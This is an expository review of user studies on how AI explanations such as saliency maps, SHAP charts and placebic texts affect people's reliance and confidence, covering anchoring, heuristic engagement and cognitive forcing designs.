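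Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that is harder to reconcile with unbiased reasoning. Participants could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's opinion. They took the strength of that opinion into account when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. An unbiased person should take it into account in both cases. The experiment did not involve AI explanations.

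### Interviews and researchers' own interpretations

Interviews provide weaker evidence. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople using cards that illustrated twelve forms of explanation in tasks from health, safety, finance and education. They studied purposes such as deciding how far to trust an AI and resolving a disagreement with it. For example, an estate agent might look at an explanation to find out why the model's price differs from her own. Comparing an explanation with one's own judgement is a sensible way to check it. The cards were mock-ups, so the interviews can't show whether people gave too much weight to agreement between an explanation and their own judgement.

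Individual comments are similarly hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI support for scoring sleep recordings, one participant wrote that explanations "were the confirmation for me". They may have been looking only for agreement, or they may have checked the explanation properly and found that it supported the score.

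Researchers can also read their expectations into explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims that used these maps as evidence about a system's behaviour. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted areas as what the system was focusing on, and in 40 they also suggested why it behaved as it did. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

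Some of the claims were too vague for any observation to refute. One was that a game-playing system had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot it. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could show that this misunderstanding had not happened. They suggest that researchers' expectations strongly influence these interpretations, but they did not measure anyone's expectations before they saw a map. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers leave claims untested than that they have confirmation bias.

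Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. One saliency map strongly highlighted the area around a tunnel, which seemed to confirm that the system had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, the highlighting around the tunnel changed, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The original map was therefore poor evidence that the system had learned a general strategy of aiming at tunnels.

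## Testing whether highlights anchor attention and judgement

Unlike confirmation bias, which starts from a belief the user already holds, anchoring starts from something she has just seen. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described how people making estimates start from an initial value, adjust it towards a plausible answer and stop too early. A loan officer who would have put an applicant's default risk at 25% on her own might see the model's estimate of 40% first, adjust downwards and settle on 35%.

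Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, summarise a later account by Strack and Mussweiler, in which people consider the anchor as a possible answer and think of information that fits it. This information still influences them after they reject the anchor. This account applies more naturally to highlights. A radiologist can't adjust a red patch on an X-ray as she could a number, but the patch suggests where the disease is, and she may then think mainly of reasons why it could be there.

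### Three effects that share a name

Researchers who study AI explanations also use "anchoring" for two other effects. One is attention capture, in which a highlight draws the eye away from the rest of an image or text. The other is the influence of first impressions, in which early experience of a model colours later trust in it. Ma, for example, describes an experiment on first impressions as a study of anchoring bias. The three effects need different tests:

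| Effect | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring of a judgement | Answers stay too close to an initial value or suggestion | Compare answers before and after the highlight, or use an anchor that carries no information |
| Attention capture | People look less at unmarked areas and miss more there | Track eye movements, or count the unmarked features people miss |
| First impressions | Trust depends on which outputs came first, even among people who have seen the same ones | Vary the order of the model's successes and failures |

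If people move towards a model's answer in a before-and-after comparison, that alone doesn't show a bias. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, who proposed that people stop exploring alternatives once an AI's decision gives them an anchor. In one of their experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with recommendations from a logistic regression model. Someone who knows that such a model is usually right should move towards its answer. A radiologist who writes down her own diagnosis before the red patch appears may also anchor on what she wrote.

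Highlights that capture attention can make people overconfident by lowering their accuracy while leaving their confidence unchanged. Imagine that radiologists read 100 scans, each with a small second abnormality that the model doesn't mark. Without highlights, they find it in 80 scans and are 82% sure on average that they have missed nothing. With a red patch over the main abnormality, they find the second one in only 65 scans and are still 82% sure. Their confidence now exceeds their accuracy by 17 percentage points instead of 2. Researchers who find no change in confidence therefore also need to check whether accuracy has fallen.

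### A garage advertisement and the price of a car

The clearest test of anchoring uses an irrelevant anchor, because nobody has a good reason to follow it. In two experiments, Haag and colleagues asked 390 people to estimate the market prices of six used cars from real German listings. In one experiment, 130 people saw listings that showed no asking price. Half of the listings carried an advertisement for garages at €60,000, which appeared three seconds before the car. The average estimate was €10,419 with the advertisement and €9,419 without it. This difference was barely significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.045).

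Some participants also saw a SHAP chart for a model's price prediction. The researchers expected the chart to weaken anchoring by making people reconsider their first idea of the price. But when the advertisement was present, people with the chart gave much the same estimates as people without it (p = 0.851).

In the other experiment, 260 people saw the asking prices. Some had a SHAP chart, some had a traffic light that compared the asking price with the model's prediction, and some had both. The light was green if the two were within 10%, yellow if they were within 20%, and red otherwise. Again, the chart alone did not significantly change how close people's estimates were to the asking price.

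For fairly priced cars, people with the traffic light gave estimates €1,917 closer to the asking price than people without help. Haag and colleagues call this stronger anchoring, but participants had just seen a green light, which meant that the price was about right. Reducing anchoring would matter for the overpriced cars, and the researchers conclude that the light did this, with or without the chart. Their evidence is that the light's effect on estimates differed significantly between overpriced and fairly priced cars.

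But the benefit was small compared with having no help. For overpriced cars, the published coefficients imply estimates only about €459 further from the asking price with the light, and €114 further with the light and chart together. These cars were listed at €2,307 and €6,038 above the model's prediction. The standard errors suggest that both shifts could be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI advice reduces anchoring, and no evidence that feature importances alone do. Haag and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were of their estimates, so we can't tell whether the anchors affected confidence.

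### Cats, horses and the parts people name

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested how highlights change people's ideas about what a model uses. Its 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a neural network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples, some of which the network had got wrong.

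Half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to give every pixel a relevance score. No participant saw a map for the photograph they had to judge.

Participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into features a map could mark, such as legs or the animal's outline, and general attributes, such as blur, lighting or the background. Features a map could mark made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who didn't.

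The maps clearly changed which features people named, but it is less clear that they made people neglect the general attributes, which Alqaraawi and colleagues mention only as a possibility. Participants listed so few features that someone could have thought about the lighting but named only the legs and tail. Leaving out the lighting would also be a mistake only if the network relied on it, which the researchers did not test. Eye tracking could have distinguished people who never looked at the background from those who looked and dismissed it.

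Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a four-point scale. The maps redirected attention in this experiment, but confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.770). People with maps predicted the network's behaviour slightly better, with 60.7% accuracy against 55.1%.

Participants did overestimate the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs. But the 67.3% figure covers people with and without maps, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs on which the network failed.

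### Longer words look more important

Highlights in text can mislead readers in a different way. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red. Participants were told that darker shades meant the word had mattered more to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. In each sentence, they rated how important one word was to the model, from 1 to 7.

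The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so anyone who read the highlights correctly would have given words of the same shade the same rating. Shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, but several irrelevant properties also affected them. Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. They were lower for words in long sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Ratings also rose gradually as participants worked through the sentences.

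A second experiment, in which 25 German speakers rated highlights from a supposed fact-checking model, again found effects of word length, sentence length and practice. On this evidence, a loan officer might think the longer word "arrears" influenced a model more than "job" when both have the same shade.

Schuff and colleagues suspected that long words seem more important because they have a larger coloured area. To test this, they ran a third experiment with 60 people and real importance scores from integrated gradients. Each participant saw some sentences with ordinary highlights, some with corrected colours and some with a small bar chart above the text. The bars were the same width for every word, and the effect of word length disappeared when participants saw them. This is good evidence that the coloured area caused the distortion, because the scores did not change.

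To correct the colours, the researchers used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. This removed the drift in ratings over time, although the drift under ordinary highlights had not been significant in this experiment. Word length still distorted the ratings just as strongly, but in a different way. Neither display removed most of the other distortions.

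Some participants judged a shade by comparing it with its neighbours. One said they rated a word 3 because its shade seemed to be the third darkest. In the first and third experiments, participants rated the same shade lower when other words in the sentence were darker. Anchoring on the darker words should have raised the rating towards theirs, so this looks more like a contrast effect.

These participants rated importance, but they never said how sure they were of the model's output or of their own reading. The experiments show that people can misread a highlight while looking directly at it. Whether this makes them overconfident in their understanding of the model depends on whether they suspect that they have misread the highlight.

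### What people infer from a mark and what they miss

Users who see a highlight in a sensible place may conclude that the model is right. They may also overlook something important because the model didn't highlight it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and describes both errors. But its summary of biases cites only one study for each and gives no rates, so we can't estimate how often users make either error.

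A sensible highlight is a weak reason to think the output is correct, because a saliency map shows where the evidence supposedly lies but not how the model used it. Müller discusses studies in which the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. For instance, if a model confuses two similar species of fox, the map may highlight the fox's face whether or not the model predicts the right species.

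There is more evidence that saliency maps increase agreement with the AI. Müller cites five publications in which people agreed with the AI more often when they saw maps, without becoming more accurate. In one, by Cau and colleagues (2023), maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. The increased agreement suggests that the maps affected people's judgement, but any of the five mechanisms could have caused it.

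As evidence that people can miss features that highlights leave out, Müller cites Puri and colleagues (2019), who had experienced chess players choose moves with the help of saliency maps of the board. One kind of map improved the players' choices, while two others made them worse. Müller points out that chess suits saliency maps unusually well because players often need to know where to look. A bad map can therefore harm their play by leading them to overlook an important piece that it leaves unmarked.

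Müller reports that in a 2019 experiment by Sayres and colleagues, explanations that marked parts of an image helped medical experts when the AI was right, but could lead them to diagnose disease in normal images. A mark on healthy tissue might draw an expert's attention to a harmless irregularity or make the AI's wrong diagnosis look better supported.

To separate these possibilities, a hospital could show radiologists the same diagnosis with the mark in the usual place, with the mark in an irrelevant place, or with no mark. Some scans would contain a second, unmarked abnormality. Eye tracking would show whether radiologists who missed it had looked at that part of the scan. The hospital would also need to ask all the radiologists how sure they were that they had found everything.

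Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 55% of these, some harm in 30% and some null result in 70%, as many studies had more than one kind of result. Müller included only studies that measured performance, so the review provides little evidence about confidence.

### Insects in two different orders

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) studied first impressions by showing 116 people the same outputs in one of two orders. Some of the participants had studied entomology at university. They all reviewed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a highlight. The labels supposedly came from an AI, but an entomologist had written them and drawn the highlights. Half of the participants saw the 19 correct labels first, and the other half saw the 21 wrong ones first.

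Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. Averaged over the whole session, people with training in entomology who saw the errors first trusted the system significantly less than each of the other groups. This sounds like a lasting first impression, but even a perfectly unbiased judge would have produced a difference. If she simply kept track of how often the labels had been right so far, these would be her estimates at each rating:

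| Pictures seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong labels first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 48% |

Her average trust rating would be about 80% in one order and 17% in the other, but her final rating would be the same in both, so the average can't distinguish bias from sensible learning.

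The change in trust over the session is more informative. The unbiased judge would revise her estimate by about 50 points in either order. In the experiment, trained participants who saw the right labels first changed their trust significantly more than those who saw the errors first. Anchoring should make both good and bad first impressions last, but only the bad ones seem to have lasted. These results fit better with the idea that trust is easier to lose than to regain.

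Everyone in this experiment saw highlights, so it can't show whether highlights strengthen or weaken first impressions.

### Kitchen rules and a rise in confidence

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) included a group that saw no explanations. The researchers asked students to check whether the staff in 30 cooking videos had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched the videos with a tool based on a neural network, which recognised some items, such as carrots, much better than others, such as pineapples. About half of the 110 students analysed started with rules that showed the network's strengths, and the rest started with rules that showed its weaknesses.

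About half of each group also saw explanations. The explanations marked the video segments the network had relied on, listed the activities it had detected there, and gave its confidence in each item.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to overreliance caused by a good first impression. But these students had seen the tool work well before they reached the rules it failed on, so they had some reason to trust it then. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes.

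The questions asked after the task are better evidence of a lasting impression, because by then everyone had worked through the same rules. Students who started with the weaknesses underestimated how accurately the network recognised the items it was good at, and were less confident in these estimates. But they chose their own searches, so they may not have seen the same outputs as the other students.

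Nourani and colleagues then asked the students to predict whether the network would match particular video frames to a search, and to rate their confidence in each prediction as low or high. Students with explanations were right 59.9% of the time and students without them 60.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Yet students with explanations rated significantly more of their predictions as high confidence.

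This is a change in confidence as well as attention. This experiment could show that, unlike the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, because a separate group worked without explanations and did equally well on the test. The effect was modest and one of many the researchers tested, and a choice between "low" and "high" confidence can't be used to calculate a calibration gap.

The order of the rules mattered here too. Without explanations, students who saw the weaknesses first were less confident in their predictions than students who saw the strengths first. Explanations significantly raised confidence among those who saw the weaknesses first, so they seem to have offset a bad first impression. But these students' doubts were justified, because their predictions were little better than guesses.

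This doesn't show that the marked segments anchored the students' judgement, because the explanations also contained lists and confidence scores, which the researchers did not vary separately. Nourani and colleagues suggest that explanations may make users wrongly believe they understand the model, but they did not test this by asking students to explain it. Students with explanations also ran fewer searches for each rule, perhaps because the marked segments saved them work or because they stopped checking sooner. It would help to repeat the experiment with irrelevant segments marked. If confidence rose just as much, the students were very unlikely to have been relying on what the segments contained.

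## Testing whether users examine the explanation or only notice it

The students who searched kitchen videos became more confident when the tool gave explanations, but no better at predicting what it would do. They may have taken the mere presence of explanations as a sign that the tool was competent or that they understood it. Relying on a rule of thumb like this, instead of examining what the explanations say, is called heuristic engagement.

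Researchers have tested for heuristic engagement in two ways. Some remove the content of an explanation but keep its form. Others keep the explanation the same and change how much effort it takes to rely on the model or check it.

### What an empty explanation should do

Suppose that the bank adds a sentence to some outputs: "The risk is 40% because the model calculated it from the applicant's data." This explanation is placebic, since the officer already knew that the model had calculated the figure from the data. Other outputs come with a real reason, and others with none. If officers are 80% sure of an output that has no explanation, their average confidence might look like this:

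| How officers judge | Output alone | Empty reason | Real reason, right output | Real reason, wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rule of thumb | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| By examining the content | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |

The bank needs all four columns. If it compared only empty and real reasons, officers might rate the two equally just because neither had any effect. If it used only right outputs, it couldn't tell whether officers with real reasons had examined them. The last column is useful only if the reason for a wrong output contains a flaw that an officer can find.

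### From the copying machine to a diet app

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes how a researcher asked each of 120 people at a library's copying machine for permission to go first. When the request was small (five pages), 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

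This suggests that people sometimes respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. But letting someone copy five pages is a small favor, and a person can agree out of politeness without believing anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Langer's team proposed that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them. A large loan might be such a prompt.

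Eiband and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a diet app to plan a day's meals for their mother. The app was a mock-up with prepared recommendations. For lunch it recommended a salad, the food the mother liked least. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app supposedly used the mother's details and how certain it was of each recommendation.

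| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, eight of ten people felt they had understood how the algorithm worked, even though the placebic texts gave almost no information about it. If this result is typical, an empty explanation can raise people's confidence in their understanding as well as their trust. However, nobody tested what participants had actually understood.

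With ten people per group, the study is too small to support firm conclusions. For the salad, an exact test of 0 against 4 gives a p-value of about 0.09. The placebic text also had some content, a promise that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. Three of the people who rejected the salad mentioned this promise, so those who chose it may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

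### Larger studies of empty explanations

Three later experiments also compared empty explanations, real explanations and no explanation. In all three, people were no more pleased with empty explanations than with no explanation.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, studied 37 students aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended maths exercises. The real explanation estimated how many attempts the student would need and showed how many their peers had needed. The placebic one said that the website recommended the exercise because its algorithm had calculated this. After five exercises, students with real explanations scored higher than those with placebic explanations or none on a combined measure of trust, which included how competent and honest the website seemed. The placebic group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any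 measure.

This contradicts the simple rule "it gives reasons, so it is competent", at least for these students. But with only 12 or 13 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students in the same group also varied in how much they read, and one student who was given real explanations admitted that they "didn't really read" them.

Shymanski and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 189 people chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answers. A second group also read a placebic text, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third group instead read a useful text, for instance that a person with a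 long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. The researchers wrote these texts themselves to match the calculator that supplied the answers.

All participants then answered ten new cases without help. Those who had read useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was significant (p = 0.0025). The difference between useful explanations and none was significant for the bonuses participants earned, but not for their average error.

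At least some participants must therefore have examined the useful explanations, because people can't learn a rule about lifespans from text they have only noticed. Yet the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that delivered them. Shymanski and colleagues showed that the difference was smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale, but they could not show the same for satisfaction with the practice session or for how helpful the explanations seemed.

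The group without explanations rated only the practice session, and the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied with that session than they were (p = 0.61). These ratings rose with participants' test results, but participants had just seen their errors and bonuses, so doing well may have made them happier with the practice.

The same researchers found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Their 108 participants practised two tactics, and a computer recommended the best move after a mistake. One group also read placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", another read useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and a third read none. In a later test without help, the group given useful explanations scored higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than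 the group given none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Shymanski and colleagues suggest that explanations may have annoyed the chess players, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They also discarded almost half of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, so the scores come from the more diligent players.

During practice, the placebic group outscored the group without explanations, but its average fell by 21% in the test. Shymanski and colleagues think the empty explanations gave these players confidence in the agent and in themselves, but they did not measure confidence, so this is a guess. Every explanation in both experiments accompanied a correct answer, so neither tested whether an empty reason makes people accept a wrong answer.

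Studies that measured other outcomes had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Pias and colleagues, in which people agreed with an AI classifier more when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. They also cite a 2021 study by Liu, in which empty explanations raised trust when people believed a human had given them, but not when they believed a machine had. Ooge and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment on image recognition in which meaningless explanations made the system seem less accurate. Those explanations conflicted with what people expected to see, and people could notice the conflict only by looking at the content.

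An empty explanation can therefore increase trust or agreement, but it doesn't do so reliably. Users can also be satisfied with an explanation because it is courteous, without becoming more confident in the output.

### Language models in place of readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) claims that written explanations inflate confidence and that the presence of text matters more than its content, but its experiments used language models as readers instead of people.

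The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values for each forecast into a short written explanation. Both language models then played the role of a non-expert reader. Across five experiments, they made 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks of forecasts, usually rating their confidence from 1 to 5.

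In the first experiment, judges estimated how far off each forecast was. Their average confidence was 3.33 when they saw neither the SHAP values nor figures for the forecasting model's usual accuracy, 3.81 when they saw both, and 3.92 when they also saw the written explanation. Most of the rise therefore came with the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the further increase with the written explanation was not significant (p = 0.62).

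Lukassen and colleagues also report that confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 among judges who saw only the basic data to 3.90 among judges who saw everything. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written explanation, so the first experiment doesn't support the claim that the text inflated confidence.

The second experiment gives some support to the idea that users notice an explanation without examining it. The task was the same, but some judges saw an explanation of a different week's forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.95 with the right one (p = 0.002) and 3.90 with the wrong one (p = 0.051). The difference between the right and wrong explanations was not significant (p = 0.12), and neither made the judges significantly more accurate.

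An explanation of the wrong week makes specific claims that conflict with the numbers beside it, so it should make a careful reader less confident. The judges did not become less confident, which suggests that they read it superficially. But the increase of 0.14 points is small, and the first experiment also compared SHAP values with and without the right explanation and found no significant effect. (It corrected for comparing five conditions, which may explain part of the discrepancy.) Not finding a difference between right and wrong explanations also doesn't prove that they had the same effect.

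Two further experiments found that the explanations had no effect on confidence. In the last one, the researchers falsified the data on recent electricity use to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when there was no written explanation, but only 15% when there was one. With explanations, they also recognised slightly more of the good forecasts as reliable (98%, against 95% without). The explanations seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, though their stated confidence in these verdicts stayed about the same.

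This is a warning for companies that use one language model to check another, but it is weak evidence about why people become overconfident. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't direct evidence about human thinking, though they suspect that people would be more susceptible. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so even if it ignores the numbers, we can't conclude that people skip explanations to save effort.

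### Making people think before they accept

In experiments that change effort, researchers show people real explanations and try to make them think harder. Designs that make users think before they can see or accept a model's answer are called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general idea of when to follow the AI. In support, they cited Bansal and colleagues for the claim that explanations can increase trust just by being there. But no group in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saw an empty explanation, so it didn't test whether presence alone increases trust.

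Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI gave the right suggestion 75% of the time. Its explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised, along with the flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction of four replacements.

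When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. For example, it might have missed the rice on a plate and suggested replacing the beans. Anyone who compared the list of ingredients with the photograph could have noticed that the list left out the rice.

Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Three forcing designs made participants click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. Another design had no AI. Each participant worked with two designs.

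| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the first choice, from 64% to 48%. Overreliance on the full decision fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change, although forcing did significantly increase the share of fully correct decisions. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

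Forcing also did not improve overall performance. People removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered performance on those meals from about 72% to 67%. Participants may have become more sceptical of every suggestion without getting much better at telling good suggestions from bad.

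The ratings only partly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Trust averaged 3.91 out of 5 with simple explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and willingness to use the system averaged 3.78 and 3.62, but neither difference was significant. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but not as more mentally demanding. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other in ratings or results.

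The stronger evidence is correlational. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Trust may have led them to accept bad suggestions, or they may have trusted the system because they didn't notice its errors.

The experiment shows that forcing can reduce overreliance, but it does not show whether forcing reduces overconfidence, because the researchers did not ask participants how sure they were of their decisions. A person who chooses first and then sees the AI agree might even become more confident.

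### People who enjoy thinking

If people accept wrong suggestions because they avoid mental effort, people who enjoy it should accept fewer. Psychologists call this enjoyment of thinking "need for cognition" and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants at the median score for need for cognition. With forcing, overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers. Among low scorers, it fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and may therefore widen the gap between them and others.

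The gap between the groups looks smaller when measured by how often people removed the right ingredient. That rate rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both increases were significant. The researchers tested the benefit within each group but not whether it differed between them, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

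People who enjoy thinking overrelied more when they saw simple explanations, which is also unexpected on the heuristic account. They were better at the task in general, so perhaps they understood the AI's suggestion well enough to follow it. People with a low need for cognition more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested (38% of the time against 16%), and those mistakes don't count as overreliance. A low overreliance rate can therefore reflect confusion as well as careful checking.

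Need for cognition, or how much a person likes to think, may affect how much explanations help, but studies disagree on who benefits more. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change how much explanations reduced overreliance on a hard task, but found no such effect. On a medium-difficulty task, an unplanned analysis suggested that explanations made less difference to people who like to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports the opposite, that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations.

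### When checking is not worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of solving a problem themselves or checking the AI's answer against what they would gain from being correct, and they accept the answer when the effort outweighs the gain.

For example, suppose an officer needs six minutes to check a feature list against a file, and her time costs the bank $1 a minute. The model is wrong in 20% of cases, and she would catch half of its errors, so checking would prevent an error in one case in ten. If an average error costs $40, checking saves $4 and costs $6, so she should skip it. If an average error costs $5,000, checking saves $500 and she should do it. If a better explanation took only 30 seconds to check, checking would be worthwhile whenever an average error cost more than $5.

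An officer who sensibly skips the check will accept every wrong output, but she becomes overconfident only if she treats the output as though she had checked it. The cost-benefit account can therefore explain overreliance without explaining overconfidence.

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation, when it gave one, showed the path it had supposedly taken. If the suggested exit was wrong, that path always went through a wall.

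In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes. On easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), a highlighted path did not reduce overreliance compared with the suggestion alone, but on hard mazes (50 by 50) it did. In an unplanned analysis, it also made people more accurate. According to the researchers, following a highlighted path saves little effort on a small maze but a great deal on a large one.

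In the second experiment, people overrelied less with highlights than with written explanations, which were directions such as "left, up, right". People given written directions overrelied about as much as people who saw only the AI's suggestion, whatever the size of the maze. If the mere presence of an explanation made the AI seem competent, as heuristic engagement proposes, the written directions should have increased overreliance.

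In a small exploratory study, the researchers then made the errors easier to see by colouring the rest of the path blue after it had crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more for highlights than for written directions.

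These results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward. They are weaker evidence against the rule of thumb, because the researchers deliberately removed features that might increase trust, calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and avoiding human-like language. Participants had also seen the AI make mistakes during their own training. People may be more likely to assume a system is competent when a bank presents it as an expert tool and they haven't seen it fail.

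The maze explanations also made the AI's answers unusually easy to verify. An explanation is verifiable if a reader can use it to check the output with less work than solving the problem from scratch. If the highlighted path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, and if it crosses one, the AI has made an error. A SHAP list doesn't allow this kind of check, because its numbers add up correctly even when the output is wrong. Paying the loan officer more to study the list might therefore make her slower without making her better at catching errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't determine from many common explanations whether a prediction is true.

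### Explanations with parts left out

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* combines both ideas by testing partial explanations, which are meant to make people think through the rest. In the first of two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All participants received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

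Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the cost-benefit account better than the view that the main problem is people not thinking enough, since a full explanation presumably makes a wrong answer easier to spot. If too little thinking were the main problem, we might have expected partial explanations to work best, because they left people the most to work out.

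It also weighs against the strong claim that people merely notice explanations. Participants caught more errors when the explanation was complete, which we would not expect if they had ignored its content. But as with the mazes, participants could check the answers themselves, while the officer can't look up whether an applicant will default.

### Fast thinking or a reasonable choice

Buçinca and colleagues base their account on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on rules of thumb (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort (System 2). In their view, users accept bad outputs because they judge the AI with System 1, and forcing designs help by getting them to use System 2.

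Critics of the theory object that speed, lack of effort and lack of deliberation don't always occur together. A loan officer might spend an hour studying the model's record and decide to accept all its outputs on loans under $1,000. From then on, she accepts these outputs in seconds without reading the explanations. She is following a rule she chose carefully, but a researcher who saw only how quickly she clicked might conclude that she hadn't thought about whether to rely on the model.

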